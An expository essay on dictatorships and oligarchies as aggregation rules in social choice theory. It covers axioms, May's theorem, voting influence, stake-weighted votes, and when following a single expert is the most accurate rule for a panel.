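# Dictatorship and Oligarchy as Aggregation Rules in Social Choice Theory

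## Aggregation rules, dictatorships and oligarchies defined

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' opinions into one collective decision. In eighteenth-century France, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda examined particular voting methods and argued over their merits. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good method should meet and worked out which of all conceivable methods could meet them together. In many settings, the only methods that meet such conditions are dictatorships, where one person's opinion becomes the group's, or oligarchies, where a fixed set of people decides and each of them holds a veto.

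In social choice theory, the words "dictatorship" and "oligarchy" don't imply tyranny. A firm whose articles leave every decision to one named partner is a dictatorship, and a jury that convicts only when all twelve jurors vote to convict is an oligarchy with twelve members.

### What goes in and what comes out

An aggregation rule is a function that maps a profile, which lists one view for each agent, to a single collective view. A view is the set of items an agent accepts from a stock common to all agents. For a hiring committee, the items might be the candidates, and each member accepts those they think are worth interviewing. A ranking can also be expressed as a set of items such as "x is at least as good as y", and a grouping of data as a set of items such as "points x and y belong together".

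Not accepting an item is different from accepting its opposite. If a panel of engineers considers "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe", those are two items, and a view may contain neither. Much of the trouble with oligarchies comes from views that contain neither an item nor its opposite.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that an aggregation rule is a mapping, not a set of instructions, so two procedures that give the same output for every profile are the same rule. Even three agents voting on a single item have 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, because their votes can form eight profiles and each profile can lead to acceptance or not.

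### The three definitions

The definitions in *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) are general enough to cover rankings, clusterings and networks. The agents are numbered 1 to n, and Eᵢ is the view of agent i.

- The dictatorship of agent i is the rule that returns Eᵢ for every profile.
- The oligarchy of a nonempty group C (a "coalition", in the usual jargon) is the rule that returns the intersection of the views of C's members, that is, exactly the items that all of them accept.
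- The intersection rule returns E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ, the items that every agent accepts. It also goes by the name of unanimity rule.

Dictatorships and the intersection rule are the extreme cases of oligarchies. If C has a single member i, the intersection of its members' views is Eᵢ for every profile, so the oligarchy of C is the dictatorship of i. If C contains all n agents, the oligarchy of C returns the intersection of all their views, which is the intersection rule.

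C must be nonempty because otherwise every item would pass the test "all members of C accept it", since there would be no member who rejects it. The rule would then accept every item for every profile, including items that nobody accepts.

With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − 1 oligarchies, one for each nonempty group C. Different groups give different rules when agents may accept or reject items freely. If agent i belongs to C but not to another group D, and everyone except i accepts some item, then the oligarchy of D accepts it and the oligarchy of C does not. Three agents have seven oligarchies: three dictatorships, three two-agent oligarchies and the intersection rule. Ten agents have 1,023.

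### Four items, three agents

Suppose agent 1 accepts a, b and c, agent 2 accepts b, c and d, and agent 3 accepts c and d. For comparison, majority rule accepts an item when more than half of the agents do.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dictatorship of agent 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
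| Oligarchy of agents 1 and 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Intersection rule | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority rule | no | yes | yes | yes |

The majority result, b, c and d, matches agent 2's view, but she is not a dictator. A dictator is a single agent, fixed before anyone votes, whose view is the outcome for every profile. If agent 2 had accepted only a, majority rule would have returned a and c, while a dictatorship of agent 2 would have returned a alone. Endriss and Grandi distinguish dictatorships from a wider class, the representative-voter rules, which always return some agent's view but not necessarily the same agent's. One such rule returns the submitted view closest to the majority result, so the agent whose view it returns depends on the profile.

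Each member of an oligarchy can block any item, but only a sole member can force one through. In the example, under the oligarchy of agents 1 and 2, agent 1 can remove b from the collective view by ceasing to accept it, but she cannot add a while agent 2 does not accept it. Enlarging the group therefore never adds items to the outcome but can remove them, as moving from the pair to the intersection rule removes b.

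On a single yes-or-no item, an oligarchy returns "yes" exactly when every member votes "yes". *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes such rules as the logical AND of the members' votes. With three agents, an oligarchy of one returns "yes" in four of the eight possible voting profiles, an oligarchy of two in two, and an oligarchy of all three in one.

### The conditions

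Theorists call the conditions they place on rules "axioms", though they are more like design requirements than self-evident truths. Seven of them come up often.

| Condition | What it requires | Do oligarchies meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The decision on an item depends only on which agents accept that item | Always |
| Neutrality | Items with the same supporters get the same treatment | Always |
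| Unanimity | If every agent accepts an item, so does the rule | Always |
| Groundedness | If no agent accepts an item, neither does the rule | Always |
| Monotonicity | Extra support for an accepted item never leads to its rejection | Always |
| Anonymity | Swapping the agents' views among them never changes the result | Only if the group is everyone |
| Collective rationality | If every individual view has a required property, so does the collective view | Depends on the property |

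The first five verdicts follow from the fact that the oligarchy of C accepts an item exactly when every member of C supports it. Acceptance depends only on who supports that item, which gives independence, and the test is the same for every item, which gives neutrality. If everyone supports an item, then every member of C does, so it is accepted. If an item is accepted, at least one agent supports it, because C is not empty. An accepted item stays accepted when it gains supporters, because every member of C still supports it.

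Every dictatorship satisfies independence, neutrality, unanimity, groundedness and monotonicity, so requiring these conditions does not rule out any dictator. This helps to explain why so many proofs end in dictatorship or oligarchy.

### Winning coalitions

Describing a rule by its winning coalitions makes its structure easier to see. A set of agents is a winning coalition for an item if the rule accepts the item when everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. An independent rule is fully determined by its winning coalitions for each item. If the rule is also neutral, the winning coalitions are the same for every item.

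With three agents, the winning coalitions under majority rule are the three pairs and the full group. Under the oligarchy of agents 1 and 2, they are {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Under the dictatorship of agent 1, they are the four sets that contain agent 1. Under the intersection rule, only the full group wins. In general, if C is the set of oligarchs, the winning coalitions are C and every larger set that includes C.

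Such a list excludes the empty set and includes every set that contains a winning coalition. It also includes the overlap of any two winning coalitions, since both contain C. Mathematicians call a collection with these three features a filter. Under majority rule, {1, 2} and {2, 3} both win but their overlap, {2}, does not, so the winning coalitions do not form a filter.

Endriss and Grandi also prove the converse, that an independent, neutral and unanimous rule is an oligarchy if its winning coalitions form a filter. Let C be the intersection of all winning coalitions. Since there are finitely many agents and the intersection of any two winning coalitions is winning, C is itself winning and therefore nonempty. Every set that contains C wins, and every winning set contains C by construction, so the rule is the oligarchy of C.

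The oligarchy becomes a dictatorship if we also assume that, whenever the agents split into two camps, one of the camps is winning. If C had more than one member, a split could divide C between the camps. Neither camp would then contain all of C, so neither would be winning. C therefore has only one member, the dictator.

### Which properties survive

Whether an aggregation rule is collectively rational depends on which property it is required to preserve. Dictatorships preserve every property, because the collective view is always one of the individual views and so has any property that all of them have.

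Oligarchies with more than one member preserve transitivity and logical consistency, but not completeness. Suppose every member ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z. Each of them, having transitive preferences, then also ranks x no lower than z, and so the group does too. The group's view is consistent because it is part of each member's view, and removing propositions from a consistent set cannot make it contradictory. Completeness, the requirement to accept either a proposition or its negation, fails when members disagree. If one oligarch thinks a bridge is safe and another thinks it is not, the group has no opinion on the bridge. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, which studies group votes on logically connected propositions, conclude that the only oligarchies that satisfy completeness are dictatorships.

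### Anonymity and the intersection rule

Here, an oligarchy is proper if its group leaves out at least one agent. Every proper oligarchy violates anonymity. If everyone except an outsider j accepts an item, the rule accepts it. If j then swaps views with a member i, i is the only one who rejects the item, and the rule no longer accepts it, although the number of supporters has not changed. In the four-item example, swapping the views of agents 1 and 3 changes the outcome for the oligarchy of agents 1 and 2 from b and c to c and d.

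The intersection rule passes this test. Its outcome in the example is c both before and after the swap, and reshuffling views among the agents can never change the outcome, because every agent has the same veto. Dietrich and List point out that it is the only anonymous oligarchy.

There is no single case against oligarchies. The complaint that some people count and others do not is a good objection to a dictator or a ruling pair, but it does not apply to the intersection rule, under which everyone is an oligarch. Objections to that rule have to be about its outcomes. Even against proper oligarchies, the complaint needs some support, since agents may differ in ways that matter to the decision; *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) treats anonymity as harder to defend than unanimity.

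The intersection rule usually accepts little. If ten agents each accept an item with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the rule accepts it only about 35 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar criticism of oligarchies, that unless there is just one oligarch, the slightest disagreement among them leads to indecision. The rule is also biased toward "no", which the word "neutrality" can hide. In the table above, neutrality means treating different items equally. In a yes-or-no vote, it often means that reversing every vote reverses the result. The intersection rule fails this second condition because when two agents disagree the result is "no", and it is still "no" if they swap votes.

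Whether this is a fault depends on the application. Endriss and Grandi mention pooling knowledge, for which the intersection rule is exactly right. Suppose each agent submits the set of possibilities they cannot rule out. One player has seen that a hidden card is red, and another has seen that it is a king. Only the king of hearts and the king of diamonds are in both sets, and this is what the two players would know if they talked. An agent who vetoes a possibility here has ruled it out, so the others should not outvote the veto.

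### Other uses of the words

Dietrich and List call the rule defined above a strong oligarchy, to distinguish it from two related rules. A weak oligarchy accepts everything its members all accept, and may accept more. An oligarchy with a default uses a preset answer whenever its members disagree, so it always produces a verdict. "Oligarchy" without an adjective means a strong oligarchy.

The standard definitions for rankings are weaker still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that a dictator in Arrow's sense is an agent whose strict preferences always become society's, though other people may decide where she is indifferent. Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) defines an oligarchy as a group that prevails when its members agree, and in which each member can block a strict social preference.

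## A yes-or-no vote: unequal treatment and lost influence

Suppose three partners in a small firm vote yes or no on whether to move to a new office. There are eight possible profiles of votes. Majority rule gives an answer for all eight, and with only one proposal the group cannot contradict itself. The partners therefore don't need a dictatorship or an oligarchy to reach a consistent decision, and if they adopt one, they can't justify its faults as necessary to avoid something worse.

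### May's theorem

Majority rule also has a proof in its favour. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that it is the only rule that gives a definite result (yes, no or a tie) for every profile and meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: swapping votes among the agents never changes the result.
- Neutrality, in its yes-or-no sense: reversing every vote reverses the result.
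- Positive responsiveness: if the result is yes or a tie, and some agents then move towards yes while nobody moves away from it, the result is yes.

Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity. Extra support must never hurt, and it must also break a tie. (The terms vary: *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) uses "monotone" for the stronger condition.)

The proof is short for three agents who all vote. By anonymity, only the number of yes votes matters, so a rule assigns one result to each of zero, one, two and three yes votes. Suppose one yes vote produced a yes or a tie. By positive responsiveness, two yes votes would then produce a yes. But two yes votes and one no are the reverse of one yes and two noes, so by neutrality one yes vote would have to produce a no, a contradiction. One yes vote therefore produces a no, and by neutrality two produce a yes. Three must also produce a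 yes, by positive responsiveness, and zero a no, by neutrality, so the rule is majority rule.

May's own version covers any number of agents and lets them abstain. Hansen (2009) gives the full argument in *Kenneth O. May*. It starts from profiles with equal numbers of yes and no votes. Reversing every vote leaves both totals unchanged, so anonymity requires the same result while neutrality requires the opposite one, and only a tie satisfies both. One extra yes vote then breaks the tie, further yes votes keep the result at yes, and neutrality makes the result no when the noes are ahead.

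Hansen shows that none of the conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that violates only that condition. For example, giving agent 1 a double vote violates only anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for a yes violates only neutrality. The theorem depends on having only two options. Hansen quotes Arrow's observation that with more than two, many methods, including plurality voting, satisfy May's conditions.

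### Which rule fails which condition

Before testing the oligarchies, the partners have to decide what happens when the oligarchs disagree. Under the definition used so far, the proposal fails and the firm stays where it is. In the other version, the result is yes if every oligarch votes yes, no if every oligarch votes no, and a tie otherwise.

| Rule for three agents, no abstentions | Anonymity | Neutrality | Positive responsiveness |
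|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of agent 1 | fails | meets | meets |
| Oligarchy of agents 1 and 2, split means rejection | fails | fails | meets |
| Oligarchy of agents 1 and 2, split means a tie | fails | meets | fails |
| Intersection rule, split means rejection | meets | fails | meets |
| Intersection rule, split means a tie | meets | meets | fails |
| Majority rule | meets | meets | meets |

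Without abstentions, a dictatorship satisfies responsiveness even though it ignores two of the three agents. It never produces a tie, so the condition requires only that extra support never hurts an alternative, and support from the ignored agents has no effect. If agents may abstain, the dictatorship fails the condition, because when agent 1, the dictator, abstains, the result is a tie that agent 2 cannot break by changing her vote.

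When a split means rejection, both oligarchies favour the status quo. When a split means a tie, they treat yes and no equally but often produce no decision. The intersection rule, for example, returns a yes for one profile, a no for one and a tie for the other six. Under the tie reading, the oligarchy of agents 1 and 2 is majority rule between those two agents, and it fails responsiveness only because agent 3 can't break their ties.

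How much this matters depends on what happens after a tie. If the firm changes nothing whenever the partners reach no decision, a tie has the same effect as a rejection. Settling ties by coin toss would treat the two answers equally. A bias towards one answer is not always a fault, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence as a case where breaking neutrality may be justifiable, and requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict breaks it deliberately.

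Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, point out that any monotone and neutral rule for two voters that never ties is a dictatorship. Suppose voter 1 votes yes, voter 2 votes no, and the outcome is, say, yes. If they exchange votes, the outcome is no by neutrality, so voter 1 gets her way in both cases. When the two agree, monotonicity ensures that the answer they share wins. Two voters must therefore accept ties, a bias towards one answer, or a dictator, whereas three voters can avoid all of these by using majority rule.

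### Equal treatment

Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, trace the appeal of May's theorem to two ideas that people associate with democracy: equity among individuals and responsiveness to their choices. Anonymity represents equity, and May remarked that anonymity was more usually called "equality".

The moral argument starts from the equal worth of persons. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* builds on the idea that each person's opinion should have equal weight. It quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl, who reasoned that people are owed equal consideration because all human beings have equal intrinsic worth. The philosopher Thomas Christiano similarly argues that people have interests in matters they can only decide together, and that giving those interests equal consideration requires giving each person equal power over the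 decision.

By this argument, a dictatorship and a ruling pair are both wrong even when they produce good decisions. Agent 3 is as connected to the firm's office as the others, but her vote could never affect the outcome. The argument does not apply to the intersection rule.

Bartholdi and colleagues think anonymity is stricter than equality requires. In their example, nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A, it carries the first two counties and wins. If voter 5 swaps votes with voter 9, A carries only the first county and loses. The rule therefore violates anonymity, although no voter has a special position in it. Their weaker test counts a rule as equitable if, for any two voters, some relabelling of the electorate puts one in the other's place without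 changing any result.

The county system passes this test, but dictatorships and proper oligarchies fail it. An oligarchy's members have vetoes and outsiders don't, so no relabelling can turn a member into an outsider. The objection from equal treatment therefore still applies even if anonymity is too strict a requirement.

### Influence

The intersection rule and majority rule each treat all agents alike, but the amount of say an agent has differs between the two rules. A common measure of an agent's say is her influence, the share of the other agents' vote patterns in which changing her vote changes the result. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, credits the idea to the geneticist Penrose and the lawyer Banzhaf, who arrived at it independently.

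For any one of three agents, the other two can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or split in either direction. Under majority rule, the agent's vote affects the outcome in the two cases where the others split. Under the intersection rule, it affects the outcome only when both others vote yes. Under the oligarchy of agents 1 and 2, agent 1's vote affects the outcome whenever agent 2 votes yes.

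| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average number of agents who get their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Oligarchy of agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intersection rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.875 |
| Majority rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.25 |

These figures treat a split as a rejection. If a coin toss decided every split instead, and a move from a certain yes to a coin toss counted as half a change, the figures would be the same.

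The total amount of influence depends on the rule. The three agents' shares add up to 1 under the dictatorship, 3/4 under the intersection rule and 3/2 under majority rule. Moving from the dictatorship to majority rule lowers agent 1's influence from 1 to 1/2 and raises that of each other agent from 0 to 1/2.

In larger groups, the intersection rule gives each agent much less influence than majority rule does. An agent's vote matters only when all the others vote yes. This is one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways the other n − 1 agents can vote, so her influence is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The lecture notes *BLR Test, Influence* (Bun, 2022) give this formula and, for majority rule, an approximation of about 0.8 divided by the square root of n. With eleven agents, each has an influence of 1/1,024 under the intersection rule and about 1/4 under majority rule. With 101 agents, each has an influence below one in 10³⁰ under the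 intersection rule and about 8 percent under majority rule.

The argument from responsiveness is that people vote so that the result will depend on what they want, and under these rules it hardly does, either because the rule ignores most of them or because each can do nothing unless all the others already agree. The last column of the table shows each agent's chance of getting her way. Under any rule in the table, she gets her way whenever her vote matters and half the time otherwise, so this chance is 1/2 plus half her influence. It is 50 percent for the two powerless partners under a dictatorship and 75 percent for everyone under majority rule.

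Majority rule maximises the average number of agents who get their way. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) mentions this result and reports that Rousseau defended majority voting on this ground in 1762. The Stanford Encyclopedia states a stronger version, the Rae-Taylor theorem, which says that majority rule maximises each individual's expected utility if everyone is equally likely to favour either option. This stronger result can hold only among rules that treat agents alike, since a dictator gets her way every time.

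All of these numbers assume that every vote pattern is equally likely, and the case against the intersection rule depends heavily on that assumption. If the ten agents in the earlier example each vote yes with probability 0.9, the chance that nine of them all vote yes and leave the decision to the tenth is about 39 percent, compared with 1/512 when all patterns are equally likely. A veto therefore gives an agent a lot of influence when most proposals are popular. It is also more valuable to people who fear change than to people who want it. Among three agents under the intersection rule, one who votes no always gets her way, while one who votes yes gets it a quarter of the time if the other two vote at random.

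Majority rule looks worse when votes are correlated. If agents 1 and 2 always vote alike, agent 3 never affects the result, even though the table lists her influence as one half. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality and rests on a view of power that cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face. A veto would let agent 3 block changes she opposes, which she can't do here under majority rule.

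A result can also be more stable when it depends on few votes. Suppose a faulty machine records each vote wrongly with probability 0.1. Under a dictatorship only one vote matters, so the result changes 10 percent of the time. Under majority rule with three voters who vote at random, it changes 13.6 percent of the time. O'Donnell explains that among rules that give both answers an equal chance, the most stable are dictatorship and its mirror image, which always does the opposite of what one agent wants. He finds this "somewhat disappointing from the standpoint of election fairness".

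A dictatorship's advantage in stability disappears if someone deliberately tampers with the votes. An adversary who can change one vote of his choice can always overturn a dictatorship, but he can overturn a three-person majority in only six of the eight profiles. Heilman shows that, with an odd number of voters, no rule that gives both answers an equal chance is harder to overturn than majority rule. Even against random errors, majority rule is the most stable in large electorates among rules that give no voter a large influence. So stability is a reason to accept a dictatorship only if the errors are random and the dictatorship's unfairness doesn't matter.

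### Non-dictatorship and anonymity

Impossibility theorems in social choice often assume non-dictatorship, a very weak condition that is easy to mistake for a requirement of equality. Non-dictatorship excludes only three of the 256 rules by which three agents can accept or reject a proposal. Anonymity leaves only sixteen, because the result can then depend only on the number of yes votes, and there are 2⁴ ways to assign a yes or a no to the four possible totals.

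Under one rule, agent 1 decides unless all the others oppose her. With three agents, this is majority rule. Dhar and colleagues use the four-agent case as an example of an unfair rule, since agent 1 has an influence of 3/4 and each of the others 1/4. The gap widens quickly as the group grows. With ten agents, agent 1 has an influence of 255/256 and the others 1/256 each, and she gets her way in 1,022 of the 1,024 profiles. The rule still satisfies non-dictatorship, because the other nine can overrule her if they all agree, but it grossly violates anonymity.

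Every oligarchy with more than one member also meets non-dictatorship, including the pair that ignores agent 3, so a rule that meets this condition may still be very unequal. But impossibility theorems are more striking when they use such a weak condition, because any requirements that conflict with non-dictatorship also conflict with the stronger condition of anonymity.

Equal influence is a weaker requirement than anonymity, but it can't always be met either. Dhar and colleagues prove that a monotone rule that never ties and is neutral between yes and no can give all n agents equal influence except when n is 2, 4 or 8. A board of four using such a rule must therefore give some members more influence than others. The intersection rule would give each member an influence of 1/8, but it is biased towards no.

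### Unequal stakes

Equal treatment seems right for the three partners partly because they all have to work in the office. If agent 1 will be there every day and the other two will visit once a year, an equal vote looks less fair. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much the decision affects a person's interests rather than how strongly she feels about it. They accept equal votes in general elections, where stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes differ greatly, they think equal votes disrespect those with the most to lose, since people who are barely affected can outvote them. They see their view as taking equal respect further than its usual defenders do.

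Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the point with three people and three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to a different person, who wants a yes, and very little to the other two, who want a no. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one, and everyone loses on the question she cares about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass. Each person then has more than half the total weight on the question that affects her most, so she meets the definition of a dictator on it. Such control is desirable on some questions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see a person's control over her own thoughts and movements as an application of the same principle.

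The egalitarian reply, which Angell and Huseby take from the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power and let each person divide it among the decisions that affect her. This works just as well in the three-person example, because each person can put all her voting power into her own question and win it. The two proposals differ when one person has more at stake overall than another. Goodin and Tanasoca would still give both the same total, partly because they fear that votes in proportion to material interests would favour people with more property. Angell and Huseby answer that equal totals are compelling only if stakes are equal too, and that having a large sum of money at stake need not mean having a strong interest, since a poor community's traditional site can matter more than a billionaire's investment.

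I find the case for unequal weights convincing on individual questions, but it gives little support to a permanent dictator.

Weights based on stakes change from one decision to the next, while a dictator, as defined, keeps her power whatever the proposal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that everyone with a stake should have some power, but under a dictatorship only the dictator has any.

Weights are also a crude way to distribute power in a small group. If the three partners hold 60, 20 and 20 percent of the votes, agent 1 is a dictator and the others have no influence. If they hold 49, 26 and 25 percent, any two of them can outvote the third, so the result is ordinary majority rule and agent 1's extra votes give her no extra influence. Unless someone holds exactly half the votes, a weighted vote among three agents on one proposal is always either a dictatorship or majority rule.

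Unequal votes might also be justified by differences in people's judgement. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes each because he thought they judged the issues better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme, and the argument from stakes does not support it, so a defence of it would have to show that unequal votes lead to more accurate decisions.

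## A panel of experts: when following one member is most accurate

Three engineers have to say whether a bridge is safe. They can get the answer wrong, unlike partners choosing an office, because the bridge is safe or unsafe however they vote. So we can ask which aggregation rule gives the right answer most often, and the best rule might ignore two of the engineers.

Suppose for now that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Each engineer has a fixed chance of being right, called her competence, which is the same whether the bridge is safe or not. Their errors are independent, so learning that one engineer is wrong doesn't change the others' chances of being wrong.

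### What ignoring people costs

The argument against a dictator is that she ignores the information in the other members' votes. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes this precise. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), members vote independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. For groups of odd size, the chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, close to 60 percent of the votes in a very large group will be correct, so the majority will be right.

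With three such engineers, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so majority rule is right 64.8 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises to 75 percent with eleven engineers and about 98 percent with 101. A dictator is right 60 percent of the time whatever the size of the panel.

An oligarchy can do worse than that. The intersection rule declares the bridge safe only if all three engineers do.

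| Rule, three engineers at 60% | Right if the bridge is safe | Right if it is unsafe | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Oligarchy of two | 36% | 84% | 60% |
| Intersection rule | 21.6% | 93.6% | 57.6% |
| Majority rule | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Although the intersection rule uses every member's judgment, it is less accurate than any single member. As the group grows, the rule's accuracy falls towards 50 percent because the result is nearly always "unsafe". An oligarchy of two is as accurate as its members are on average, so accuracy falls when a dictator shares power with a less competent colleague.

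These figures treat both errors as equally bad, which is implausible for bridges. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, allow one error to be worse than the other, and their formula justifies the intersection rule in some cases. Three votes for "safe" make the odds 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1, that the bridge is safe, while a two-to-one vote makes them only 1.5 to 1. If wrongly opening the bridge is between 1.5 and 3.375 times as bad as wrongly closing it, the panel should open it only when all three agree. If it is ten times as bad, the panel should close the bridge however its members vote, since even three votes for "safe" from such engineers are too weak as evidence.

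### When one vote should outweigh the rest

Now suppose that one engineer is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are each right 60 percent of the time. Majority rule is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the panel would do better to follow the expert and ignore her colleagues, even though this discards the information in their votes.

Nitzan and Paroush found the best way to weight members' votes, as did Shapley and Grofman (1984) independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Each member with competence p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and the side with the larger total weight wins. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a member who is right half the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60 percent of the time and 2.20 for one who is right 90 percent of the time. A member who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight,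 so her vote counts in favour of the answer she rejects.

The formula follows from comparing odds. A "yes" from someone with competence p multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by p/(1 − p), and a "no" from her divides them by the same factor. Since the errors are independent, the panel can multiply these factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Choosing the more likely answer for every profile gives the most accurate rule.

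The condition for a dictatorship comes directly from this. Assume everyone is better than a coin toss. If the expert's weight exceeds the sum of all the others, her side has the greater weight in every profile, so the best rule always returns her answer. If it is less than the sum, there is at least one profile, the one where everybody opposes her, in which the panel should overrule her. Following one expert is therefore best exactly when her weight exceeds the sum of the rest. (If the two are equal, following her is as good as any other rule.)

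Following the expert alone is most accurate when her odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed the product of her colleagues' odds. Her odds are 9, while two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time have a product of 1.5² = 2.25. Five such colleagues reach 7.6 and six reach 11.4, so at least six must agree to outweigh her.

| Colleagues at 60% | Expert alone | Majority of the whole panel | Best weighted rule |
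|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 79.2% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 78.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 79.3% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| 32 | 90% | 90.1% | 94.2% |

With six colleagues, the best rule overrules the expert only when all six oppose her, and even then they are right just 56 percent of the time. Dictatorship is no longer optimal, but it is only a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than the best rule. Majority rule with equal votes is much less accurate, and it does not match the expert's accuracy until she has 32 colleagues. Its accuracy even falls slightly when the number of colleagues rises from two to four. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes this kind of initial decline, which occurs when the added members are so much weaker that the loss of average ability outweighs the gain in numbers.

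Dictatorship by the best member is not always the most accurate rule, though. Shapley and Grofman consider a panel with competences of 90, 90, 60, 60 and 60 percent. Following one of the two best members gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while majority rule does so 87.7 percent of the time. The optimal rule follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7 percent.

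Small changes in a colleague's competence can also end an expert's rule. With competences of 55, 60 and 70 percent, the third member should decide alone, but if the first member improves to 65 percent, majority rule becomes optimal. The third member's weight stays the same because it depends only on her own competence, but the other two together now outweigh her. The argument therefore supports letting a particular person decide a particular sort of question with particular colleagues, which is a much weaker conclusion than that she should rule.

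Under certain assumptions about how competence varies, *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that following the expert is far more likely to be optimal than majority voting is, especially in large panels. But on many panels neither rule is optimal, and majority rule may still be more accurate than following the expert. Suppose one member is right 70 percent of the time and four are right 60 percent of the time. The best rule gives the first member extra weight without making her a dictator. Majority rule is right 71.7 percent of the time, against 70 percent for following the expert.

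### Finding the expert

The panel doesn't need to know the expert's competence precisely. If her two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time, she should decide alone as long as her own accuracy is above about 69 percent. Mistaking 80 percent for 90 would therefore not change who should decide.

The panel does need to know which engineer is the most accurate. Picking one of the three at random gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for majority rule. Appointing a dictator beats majority rule only if the panel picks her more than 64 percent of the time.

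The expert is fairly easy to identify from a record of past answers if someone later learns the truth. After about fifteen questions, the expected gap between the expert's score and a colleague's is twice its standard error. But panels often have no such record. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) report in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that members can instead be scored by how often they agree with the majority. In the panel of three, the expert agrees with the majority 82 percent of the time and each colleague 76 percent. This difference can identify the expert in principle, but it would take about 460 questions to do so as clearly as fifteen questions with known answers. The method also depends on members judging independently, because if her colleagues share a mistaken belief, an expert who rejects it looks less competent than they do.

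The panel could instead ask other people to rate its members, but the raters make mistakes too. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge with competence q, who perceives an expert's competence p as qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). If q is 80 percent, a member with 90 percent competence appears to have 74 percent, and one with 60 percent appears to have 56 percent. These errors make the members look more alike, so five colleagues, rather than six, would be enough to outweigh the expert. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that when the panel has to estimate fixed but unknown competences from data, no single rule for using the estimates is optimal.

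Professional titles are a poor substitute for measured competence. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined several doctors' independent diagnoses of structured online cases and found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. The doctors submitted lists of possible diagnoses rather than yes-or-no votes, so the result doesn't test the log-odds condition directly. But it suggests that specialists' advantage over their colleagues is often too small to justify leaving the decision to one of them.

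In politics, uncertainty about competence also raises a moral objection. The philosopher David Estlund, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, accepts that some citizens judge better than others. But he argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are, so the people they would exclude could rightly object to their rule. Unlike the objection about equal treatment, this one depends on how good the evidence of competence is. It is much weaker against a panel of engineers with a long public record of correct and incorrect predictions.

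### Errors that overlap

The 79.2 percent figure for majority rule depends on the engineers' independence as well as their competence. Suppose the two weaker engineers trained together and always give the same answer. Their answer then wins every majority vote, so the panel is right only 60 percent of the time. Suppose instead that no two of the three engineers are ever wrong about the same bridge, which is possible because their error rates of 10, 40 and 40 percent add up to less than 100. At least two are then right about every bridge, so majority rule is always right. The best engineer is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, so a dictatorship of that engineer is more accurate than majority rule in the first case and less accurate in the second.

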